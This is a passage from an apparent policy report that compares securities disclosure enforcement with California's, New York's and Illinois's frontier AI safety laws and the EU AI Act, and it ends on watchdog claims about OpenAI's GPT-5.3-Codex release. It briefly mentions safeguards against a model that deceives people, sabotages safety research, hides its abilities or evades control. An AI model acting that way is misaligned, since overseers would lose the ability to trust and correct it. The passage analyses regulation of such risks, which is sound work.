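The disclosure score covers six requirements, such as delivering a prospectus and reporting managers' pay. The liability score is higher when investors have to prove less to recover losses from a misleading prospectus. A country gets full marks if they need only show that the prospectus was misleading, a third if they must also show carelessness, and zero if they must show intent or gross negligence. The public enforcement score combines the regulator's independence, its powers to make rules, investigate and give orders, and the criminal penalties available.

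| Country | Disclosure | Private liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| United Kingdom | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Germany | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

La Porta and colleagues use a Dutch case to show why the burden of proof matters. In 1987 and 1988 the bank ABN Amro underwrote bonds guaranteed by Co-op AG, a German company. The prospectus complied with the law on company accounts but left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of DM 1.5 billion. Investors bought the bonds anyway, although Grossman's argument implies that they should have treated the omission as a bad sign. The price collapsed when newspapers published bad news about Co-op. The Dutch courts held the bank liable because an underwriter must investigate for itself, but only after long and expensive litigation.

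La Porta and colleagues then compared the scores with seven measures of stock market development, allowing for income per head, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights under company law. Moving from Dutch disclosure rules to American ones was associated with 52% more listed companies per head, and moving from Danish liability rules to American ones with 28% more. When they tested all three scores together, disclosure was statistically significant for all seven measures, liability for three and public enforcement for none.

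La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer concluded that public enforcement mattered little. In an earlier draft with the same title (2002), they had found that it benefited markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. The published version still reports some benefit in the richer half of the sample, so the change was partly in emphasis.

The case for private liability is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Countries with strict disclosure rules tend to make suing easier too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The liability score also covers only prospectuses, so it doesn't measure liability when a company leaves something out of its annual report five years after selling its shares.

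### Counting the regulator's staff

The World Bank soon advised that private enforcement did more than public enforcement to develop securities markets. In *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) thought this advice was premature, because a regulator's formal powers deter nobody if it lacks the staff to use them. They measured each regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget per billion dollars of national income.

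Jackson and Roe's rankings differ a good deal from the earlier scores. France scores well above average on formal powers, but its regulator's budget, relative to the size of the economy, was only about a third of the average. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight. Japan's score of zero for public enforcement also looks odd because, as Jackson and Roe mention, its officials rely on informal discussion and guidance.

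In the main sample of 34 countries with budget figures, a regulator's budget one standard deviation higher was associated with a stock market nearly twice the average size relative to the economy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score for disclosure rules was associated with a market less than 20% larger. The liability score was rarely significant once the model included regulators' resources, and its estimated effect was often negative.

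A few unusual places strongly influence these results. Hong Kong has a huge stock market and a very well-funded regulator. Nigeria reported a regulatory budget four times as large as America's relative to the size of its economy, and Jackson and Roe suspect a misplaced decimal point, corruption or jobs that involve no work. When they gave such cases less weight, regulators' resources were significant in 50% of the tests and disclosure rules in 63%, while private liability still did poorly.

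Large markets may also produce large regulators, since a country where many voters own shares has good reason to pay for officials to protect them. La Porta and colleagues argued against this kind of reverse causation partly on the ground that the expensive parts of the law, such as an independent regulator, seemed not to matter. That argument fails if regulators' budgets do matter.

They had also relied on legal history. Countries with English-style common law protect investors better, and they acquired that legal tradition long before they had modern stock markets. But Jackson and Roe found that common-law countries also tend to spend more on regulators, so legal history can't show whether lawsuits or regulators made the difference. Jackson and Roe believe that causation runs in both directions.

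Later research may have settled part of this. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang accept that cross-country comparisons are poorly suited to proving causation, but say that studies with better data now show that enforcement affects markets. Jackson is defending his own earlier conclusion. The American studies he and Zhang have in mind concern the SEC's actions and how it allocates its resources, so they support public enforcement but don't show that it works better than private suits.

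### The same European rules under different enforcers

The European Union's rules on market abuse and company transparency offer a better comparison because they required similar content everywhere. Governments adopted the rules at different times, often because of their own legislative timetables, so Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) compared countries that had already adopted them with countries that had not.

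Shares became easier to trade after countries adopted the common rules. The gains were greater where regulation was already good and enforcement was strict, so the rules widened the differences between national markets.

There is some disagreement about when the market abuse rules started to matter. A critique that borrows the study's title, *Capital-market effects of securities regulation*, objects to Christensen, Hail and Leuz's use of the date each country signed the rules into law. An earlier study by Cumming, Johan and Li (2011) used the date the authorities put them into practice, with computerised surveillance of trading. Both studies found that trading became easier, so the critique does not overturn the main result, but the date matters for explaining why. An improvement that began with the surveillance would suggest that traders cared about getting caught, while one that began when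 the rules were signed into law could reflect either the new duties or the expectation of enforcement.

The European evidence suggests that disclosure laws work through sanctions rather than through publication alone, but it cannot isolate the effect of sanctions for omissions. The market abuse rules also restrict insider trading and manipulation, and a country that enforces disclosure strictly probably enforces those restrictions strictly too.

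### Making it harder for American investors to sue

In the United States, four legal changes reduced the threat of private suits while the SEC's reporting requirements stayed much the same.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbour* that lets a company defeat a private suit over a mistaken forecast if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. About a year later, SEC staff reported that companies still seemed reluctant to say significantly more about the future.

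By contrast, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, found that more of the 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies they studied issued earnings and sales forecasts after the Act, and that the average number of forecasts rose.

The two findings may be compatible. According to a Newswise press release on an earlier version of the study, 547 companies made 1,178 forecasts in 1994 and 1996 combined, or only about one per company per year. A clear statistical increase from such a low level could still have looked unimpressive to the SEC's staff. The whole increase can't be attributed to the Act without further evidence, because the Act covered all these companies at once and the technology boom gave them other reasons to talk about their prospects.

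In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in *In re Silicon Graphics* that investors must begin a case with detailed facts strongly suggesting deliberate recklessness. Most other federal courts applied an easier test, which allows a comparison between regions. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies affected by this kind of legal change with companies that were not, and found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when their risk of being sued fell and more when it rose.

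In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or managers on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made these suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first. Boards seldom agree to sue their own members. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, compared companies before and after their states adopted these laws, with companies elsewhere as a control group. The protected companies issued more earnings forecasts, made more voluntary filings with the SEC and wrote longer discussions of their business in their annual reports.

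The increase in disclosure was larger where the risk of derivative suits had been high, as one would expect if fear of suits had kept managers quiet. But it was also larger at companies whose shareholders had relied more on lawsuits to discipline managers, so some companies may have disclosed more to reassure investors who had lost a means of control. If so, the change in liability increased disclosure through the information channel.

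The fourth change concerned foreign companies. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court limited claims under the main antifraud law, including Rule 10b-5, to securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought in the United States. Someone who had bought the Australian bank's shares in Sydney could no longer sue under this law, even though the bank was also listed in New York.

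*What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2018) measured share prices around March 29, 2010, when the justices' questions at the hearing signalled how they would rule. It compared foreign companies listed in the United States with similar companies that the ruling would not affect. The foreign companies' shares rose or hardly moved, though they should have fallen if investors had valued these suits as a check on managers.

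This fits the objection that shareholders mostly pay such damages to each other. It is weaker evidence about liability in general, because people who bought the shares on an American exchange could still sue and the SEC could still act. The share prices also do not show whether the companies later disclosed more or less.

### What companies write when they fear a suit

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no sign that the companies' disclosure improved after the lawsuits. The companies generally gave investors less information, even though the 1995 safe harbour was available throughout.

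A lawsuit usually follows a collapse in the share price, after which a company may have new managers and a less predictable business. Those troubles could explain some of the silence. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawsuits teach companies to be candid. Managers seem to learn instead to avoid statements they could later be held responsible for.

Risk warnings are different because they can protect the company that gives them. The 1995 Act encouraged companies to attach warnings to their forecasts, and from late 2005 the SEC required most of them to include a risk factors section in their annual reports. Critics often call these sections boilerplate, since a warning that "competition may reduce our sales" could appear in almost any company's report.

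The sections do contain information, however. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies list more risks and give more space to the kinds they actually face. *Lazy Prices*, the study discussed earlier, found that changes in this section predicted later share returns especially well, so even a section of mostly standard wording can be informative when the wording changes.

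Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compared companies' risk warnings before and after the SEC made them mandatory in 2005. It found that while the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote more readably. The other companies largely caught up once the rule took effect. Liability had thus produced better warnings at the companies most likely to be sued, but the rest reached a similar standard only under the mandate.

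### Why the results conflict

A company can be liable both for hiding something and for saying something that turns out to be wrong. Managers can avoid the second kind of liability by not making forecasts, which American law does not generally require.

Spindler, in *Integrity and innovation in the public capital markets*, gives an example of how liability for honest error can deter a worthwhile project. An entrepreneur owns a firm worth $10 and can start a project that will add either $3 or $5, with equal chances. He sells the firm to the public for its expected value of $14. Half the time it turns out to be worth only $13, and the buyers may sue him over the prospectus. He told no lie, but the lawsuit leaves him with a risk he had meant to sell. If he dislikes risk enough, he will abandon a project worth $4 on average. The example assumes that courts sometimes mistake a disappointing result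 for a misleading statement, and an honest entrepreneur has much less to fear where judges can reliably tell the two apart.

The same change in liability can therefore have opposite effects on different statements. Suppose a company knows it is about to lose its largest customer. Announcing this early would cost it $1.5 million, because lenders would raise their rates. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of paying $10 million in damages, an expected cost of $2 million, so it makes the announcement.

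The company is also considering whether to publish a sales forecast, which would attract investors and bring it $300,000. The forecast has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a tenth of wrong forecasts lead to the same $10 million in damages. The expected cost is $400,000, so the company does not publish the forecast.

If the damages are halved, silence about the customer costs only $1 million, less than announcing the loss would, so the company hides it. The forecast costs $200,000 and brings in $300,000, so the company publishes it. Investors hear more about the company's hopes and less about its problems. A researcher who counted only forecasts would conclude that lower liability had improved disclosure.

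This explains much of the American evidence. The 1995 safe harbour reduced companies' liability for mistaken forecasts without giving them a new right to hide bad news, so forecasts increased. Investors in class actions typically claim that managers concealed bad news. An early profit warning limits the damages, since fewer people will have bought shares at the inflated price. After *Silicon Graphics*, class actions were less likely, so managers had less reason to issue these warnings. Profit warnings are also forecasts, which could be why Houston and colleagues found fewer forecasts.

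In derivative suits, by contrast, damages don't depend on how many people bought shares before the truth came out, so warning investors early gives managers less protection. Managers may see a forecast mainly as something a shareholder could quote against them. That would explain why forecasts increased when states restricted these suits. This explanation plausibly reconciles the studies, but none of them tested it directly.

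The international studies conflict for other reasons. La Porta and colleagues measured how easily investors can win a case over a prospectus, while Jackson and Roe measured how many officials a country employs. Both judged success by the size of the stock market. A larger market is good evidence that investors feel protected, but does not show that companies omit fewer important facts, and it shows even less about whether they manage dangers better.

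### Separating suits, officials and publication

The evidence for private suits is strongest where the law makes it fairly easy to recover losses from a misleading prospectus, and where the suits give managers a reason to release bad news early. Even there, the international evidence weakens once researchers control for regulators' resources. The case is weakest for suits over forecasts, because they seem to discourage useful statements, and for the additional claims that *Morrison* removed, because investors apparently did not value them.

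The evidence for public enforcement is more consistent. It includes Jackson and Roe's data on regulators' budgets, findings from Europe, and the spread of better risk warnings after 2005. The remaining doubt is mostly about cause and effect, since countries choose how strictly to enforce their laws.

Both international studies found that disclosure rules were associated with larger markets, often more reliably than private liability was. This does not show that publication alone was responsible. As Jackson and Roe point out, public officials usually enforce the disclosure rules, and a company that breaks them may also face private suits. None of these studies includes a group of companies that had to publish the same facts with no sanction.

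The *Macquarie* decision on pure omissions could provide a cleaner test of how private suits affect disclosure. Before 2024, the federal appeals court in New York allowed some investors to sue under Rule 10b-5 when a company left a known threat out of its annual report, while the Ninth Circuit did not. The Supreme Court's ruling reduced liability in one region and changed little in the other, and companies in both kept the same reporting duties and the same SEC oversight. Researchers could check how many companies in each region had reported threats, such as a new regulation or a failed product, before they became public. They would need to account for companies that investors could have sued in either region.

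The SEC could test public enforcement by choosing at random which companies' annual reports receive an extra review and telling those companies beforehand. If they then disclosed more known threats than the others, the expected review would be the likely reason. Researchers would also have to track accidents, recalls or regulatory violations in both groups using records the companies did not write, because otherwise a company could appear to have improved when it had only hired a more careful lawyer.

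## What AI safety documents must contain and who can punish an omission

California, New York and Illinois have disclosure laws for developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the similar New York and Illinois laws start a year later. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. None of the three state laws lets the public sue over a missing or misleading safety document, so the threat of liability comes from officials.

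### California's documents and their readers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The documents concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

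A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

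Developers send other documents only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers of every size must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law does not cover these documents, and from 2027 the public will see only an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

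Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, but SB 53 does not require the emergency office to share the internal-use summaries with the attorney general. The law expressly lets the office pass incident reports to other agencies, but it limits access to the summaries to staff who need them. The officials most likely to notice a gap in a summary therefore cannot seek a penalty for it themselves.

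Employees may help close that gap. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general. If her employer retaliates, she can sue and recover her legal fees. But she gets no share of any penalty, unlike a person who exposes fraud under the False Claims Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators also removed contractors from the protection.

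A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what it removed and why, so readers can usually see that something is missing. Andrea Martinez points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents, and thinks the law could conflict with confidentiality agreements developers have signed with other firms.

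### When silence is a violation

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers half-truths, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer that never checked its claim could therefore be liable, much like an underwriter that failed to investigate a prospectus.

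The penalty section covers pure omissions, which the ban on false statements does not. A large developer is subject to a penalty if it fails to publish or send a "compliant document" or fails to report a critical safety incident. The good-faith exception excuses neither failure because it applies only to the ban on false statements. A developer can therefore be penalized for publishing no framework, or one that skips a required subject, even if it makes no false statement.

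Whether a developer can be penalised for an omission depends largely on whether the law lists the omitted information as required content. Suppose a developer runs twenty tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two give alarming results. If the tests were part of the assessments in its framework, the transparency report must summarise the results, and leaving out the alarming ones would probably make the report both non-compliant and misleading. If an engineer ran those two tests on her own initiative, nothing on the list clearly requires the developer to mention them, and it would be liable only if something it published was misleading without them.

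The duty to report on internal use has a similar gap, because it covers "any assessment" the developer has made. Like the chemical company that avoids testing its solvent, a developer that assesses less has less to report, unless its framework commits it to the assessment.

The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many near misses. If thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Assembly committee's analysis lists this limit among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. New York's law originally covered the theft or escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review, but now uses California's definition.

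SB 53 requires smaller developers to report incidents and bans them from making false statements, but its penalty section names only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore break these rules without facing a penalty under the law.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

In the words of the Assembly committee, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law does not set a safety standard, but once a large developer has published its framework, failing to follow it violates the law, even if the developer has made no false statement.

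This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to give outside testers 30 days with every new model, while another promises to use outside testers "where appropriate". If both release a model after five days of testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

Penalties this low give developers a fairly weak incentive to be vague. Suppose the first developer sees a 20% chance that it will break its promise in a given year, and a 50% chance that the attorney general would then win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The promise would cost it an average of $100,000 a year in penalties, which it might pay to reassure one large customer. If the maximum were $100 million, the average would rise to $10 million, and the developer's lawyers would probably ask for vaguer wording. Raising the penalty for breaking a framework could therefore make frameworks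 weaker, unless the law also required them to be specific.

A developer can also change its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could perhaps shorten the testing period, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later. But publication at least lets critics compare the old and new promises and ask why the developer changed them.

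California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A promise to use testers "where appropriate" is therefore more likely to fall short of New York's requirement. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists the level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

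### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in who receives the confidential documents and who checks them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
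| Recipient of internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties for disclosure breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
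| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended text contains no such ban. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

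The original RAISE Act also prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in their documents, the National Law Review reports. The amended ban no longer mentions omissions, although a large developer can still face a penalty for an incomplete document. It also no longer requires the developer to have known that its statement was false. The statement must now have been reasonable as well as honest, so careless statements are easier to punish.

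New York added one duty that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its major owners, among other things. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, which is only $365,000 a year. However, the office can also make rules and consider requiring further reports, so it could close some of the statute's gaps.

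Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its ban on false statements applies from 2027. Developers must send incident reports to both the attorney general and the emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The official who can sue will therefore receive them directly.

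The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says has no equivalent in California or New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the bill also sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. Cooley, another law firm, describes the change in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a move from transparency to verification.

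An auditor with access to internal records could discover tests that a developer left out of its report, which no outside reader can do. But the developer hires the auditor, and auditors who exposed fraud at American companies often lost the client. An auditor checking compliance also checks only whether the developer kept its promises, so if a framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", there may be few violations to find.

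Two California bills from 2025 address AI auditors. AB 1405 would make them enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but a careless certification might have left injured people worse off than no certification.

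### The European version

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which requires a framework and a report on each model. Under the code, the provider sends both documents to the European Commission's AI Office and has to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

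Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties. The Commission can also fine a provider for an incomplete answer to a formal request for information, which officials can use to ask about a suspected omission. Europe thus relies less on public readers than the American states do, and more on officials who can impose large fines.

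### What a $1 million penalty can change

For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, just short of the level at which California counts it as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Private developers' revenue figures are often unaudited, so the example of a bigger company uses a round number. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

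In the earlier example, fixing a hazard costs a firm $5 million and disclosing it costs $8 million in lost profit. If the firm is an AI developer and hides the hazard, it has a 20% chance of paying the maximum penalty for one violation.

| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty for hiding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $0.2 million | Hide |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | $0.6 million | Hide |
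| $10 million (SB 53 before amendment) | $2 million | Hide |
| $30 million (repeat violation in New York before amendment) | $6 million | Fix |
| $600 million (EU, on turnover of $20 billion) | $120 million | Fix |

Getting caught would reveal the hazard, so the developer could also lose the $8 million of profit. That adds $1.6 million to the expected cost of hiding the hazard but does not change any of the choices. In California, the developer would save money by hiding the hazard even if it were certain to pay the penalty, as long as customers never reacted.

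The penalty applies to each violation, and hiding one hazard might involve several. A developer could omit the hazard from a transparency report, make a misleading statement about it and break its own framework. But at a 20% chance of punishment, the attorney general would need to prove 25 violations for the expected penalty to equal the $5 million cost of the repair. Delaying a model might cost a leading developer far more than $5 million, and then even New York's original penalties would be too small.

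The European figure is a maximum, and a typical fine would probably be much lower. But because the maximum rises with turnover, the regulator can still impose a fine that a very large company would notice. The American limits do not rise with turnover.

Penalties this small can still matter when a problem is cheap to fix, or when the lawsuit would do more damage than the penalty. A state's claim that a developer lied about catastrophic risk could worry customers and investors much more than a $1 million penalty would. In that case, liability works mostly by informing them of the alleged lie.

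### Which duties depend on readers

Several of the duties combine the two channels, and the confidential reports do not fit neatly into either.

| Duty | Who can respond | How it could change conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Customers, researchers, journalists, attorney general | Information, plus liability for breaking it |
| Publish a transparency report | Customers, researchers, journalists | Mainly information, through expert readers |
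| Report incidents and internal-use risks | State officials | Official review, backed by liability for not reporting |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | Attorney general | Liability |
| Protect employees who report danger | Employees, attorney general | Liability, by making detection more likely |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois) | Auditor, readers of the results | Expert reading, backed by liability |

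The transparency report depends most on experts, because few customers can judge whether a test of weapons knowledge was any good.

The confidential reports resemble the early securities filings that government staff read before a sale. But SB 53 does not let California's emergency office delay a model's release, so a developer has much less reason to answer an awkward question quickly. The Illinois auditor is a full gatekeeper only if a bad audit can stop a release.

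A manager who must send the state a quarterly summary may ask for a better risk assessment, as Sale's theory of disclosure suggests. But a developer could also meet this requirement with very little work.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and threatened states' broadband funding. Six months later the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

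In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt some state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that it would also apply the states' approach nationally. Developers might then owe much the same documents to a different enforcer. Jackson and Roe's work on securities regulators suggests that the enforcer's staff and powers would determine whether this change strengthened or weakened the duty.

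*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that federal policy was still under discussion.

### Transparency first, or liability traded away?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. He then appointed an expert group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The group argued that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks, and that officials and outside experts need this information to make good policy. It compared the problem to tobacco companies hiding their research on smoking.

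Ziosi and colleagues argue for a "trust but verify" approach because legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the results to write better laws.

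On this view, SB 53 could succeed without making any developer safer at first, as long as it produces good evidence. That answers some of the objections to its low penalties, but it makes omissions more serious, because a legislator who sees only the favourable tests will learn the wrong lesson. Near misses would be especially useful evidence, but the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many of them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

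Verification is also the weaker half of California's SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties but doesn't require an audit, and it gives officials no new power to inspect a developer. Illinois comes closer to the principle of verification. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group and write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, a developer that supported SB 53. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI, and one of its writers works at California's emergency office. Some of the people judging the approach therefore helped design it or now work for companies it regulates, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

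The bills offer considerable support for the criticism that legislators traded liability away. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused death, injury or property damage or threatened public safety. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalties would have started at about $10 million and $30 million. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the later state bills dropped such liability. Legislators then removed SB 53's audit requirement, cut its maximum penalty by 90%, and no longer required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. According to the Assembly committee, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

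SB 1047 never became law, so its defeat took away no existing right. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place. Someone injured by an AI model can still sue for negligence where ordinary law allows it, and a published framework may help show that the developer knew of the danger or skipped its own precautions. The $1 million limit does not apply to damages in such a suit.

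## Who reads AI safety documents and what has followed

California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but somebody first has to compare the framework with what the developer did. The most prominent attempts to do this in 2026 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that started in early 2024, is funded by donations and runs its campaigns mostly with volunteers. It cannot sue, but it checks whether AI companies follow their stated policies, publishes the gaps and presses the companies to close them.

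Other expert readers have different access and different powers.

| Reader | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog groups | Published documents, released models | Publicise a gap, complain to officials |
| Academic raters | Published documents | Score companies against each other |
| Journalists and business analysts | Published documents, leaks, interviews | Warn the public and customers |
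| Corporate customers | Published documents, their own tests | Buy elsewhere |
| Invited evaluators | Whatever the developer shows them | Report problems, within the terms of their access |
| Auditors (Illinois, from 2028) | Internal records | Report broken promises |
| State officials | Published documents, confidential reports | Ask questions; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU officials | Full frameworks and model reports | Demand information, impose fines |

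Watchdogs can criticise a developer freely, but they see only what it publishes. The developer may show much more to evaluators it invites, but they depend on it for future invitations.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for rating dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised not to release a model with that rating until it had put safeguards in place.

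OpenAI did have some safeguards against malicious users. According to its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and diverted suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Preparedness Framework also called for protection against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without that protection, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

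OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

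Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

That last argument seems the strongest. OpenAI could have published a revised framework with its reasons. Instead, it used its report on the model the rule covered to explain what the rule meant. If officials accept this, a developer can wait for a model's test results before deciding what it has promised. Still, a developer can write an unclear sentence by accident, and a penalty would be hard to justify if both readings were reasonable.

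The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. When the Midas Project made its next allegations seven months later, there was still no public sign that an official had acted on this allegation.

OpenAI had published both the promise and the report, which gave an expert reader, the Midas Project, enough information to find a possible breach. But the watchdog could do no more than generate bad publicity, so any further pressure to change would have had to come from customers or the attorney general.

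### The missing risk tiers

The allegations of September 2026 concern OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May and designated as its official framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI rates the danger of a model's abilities in tiers from 1 to 3. For example, a Tier 1 model gives hackers limited help with known methods, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

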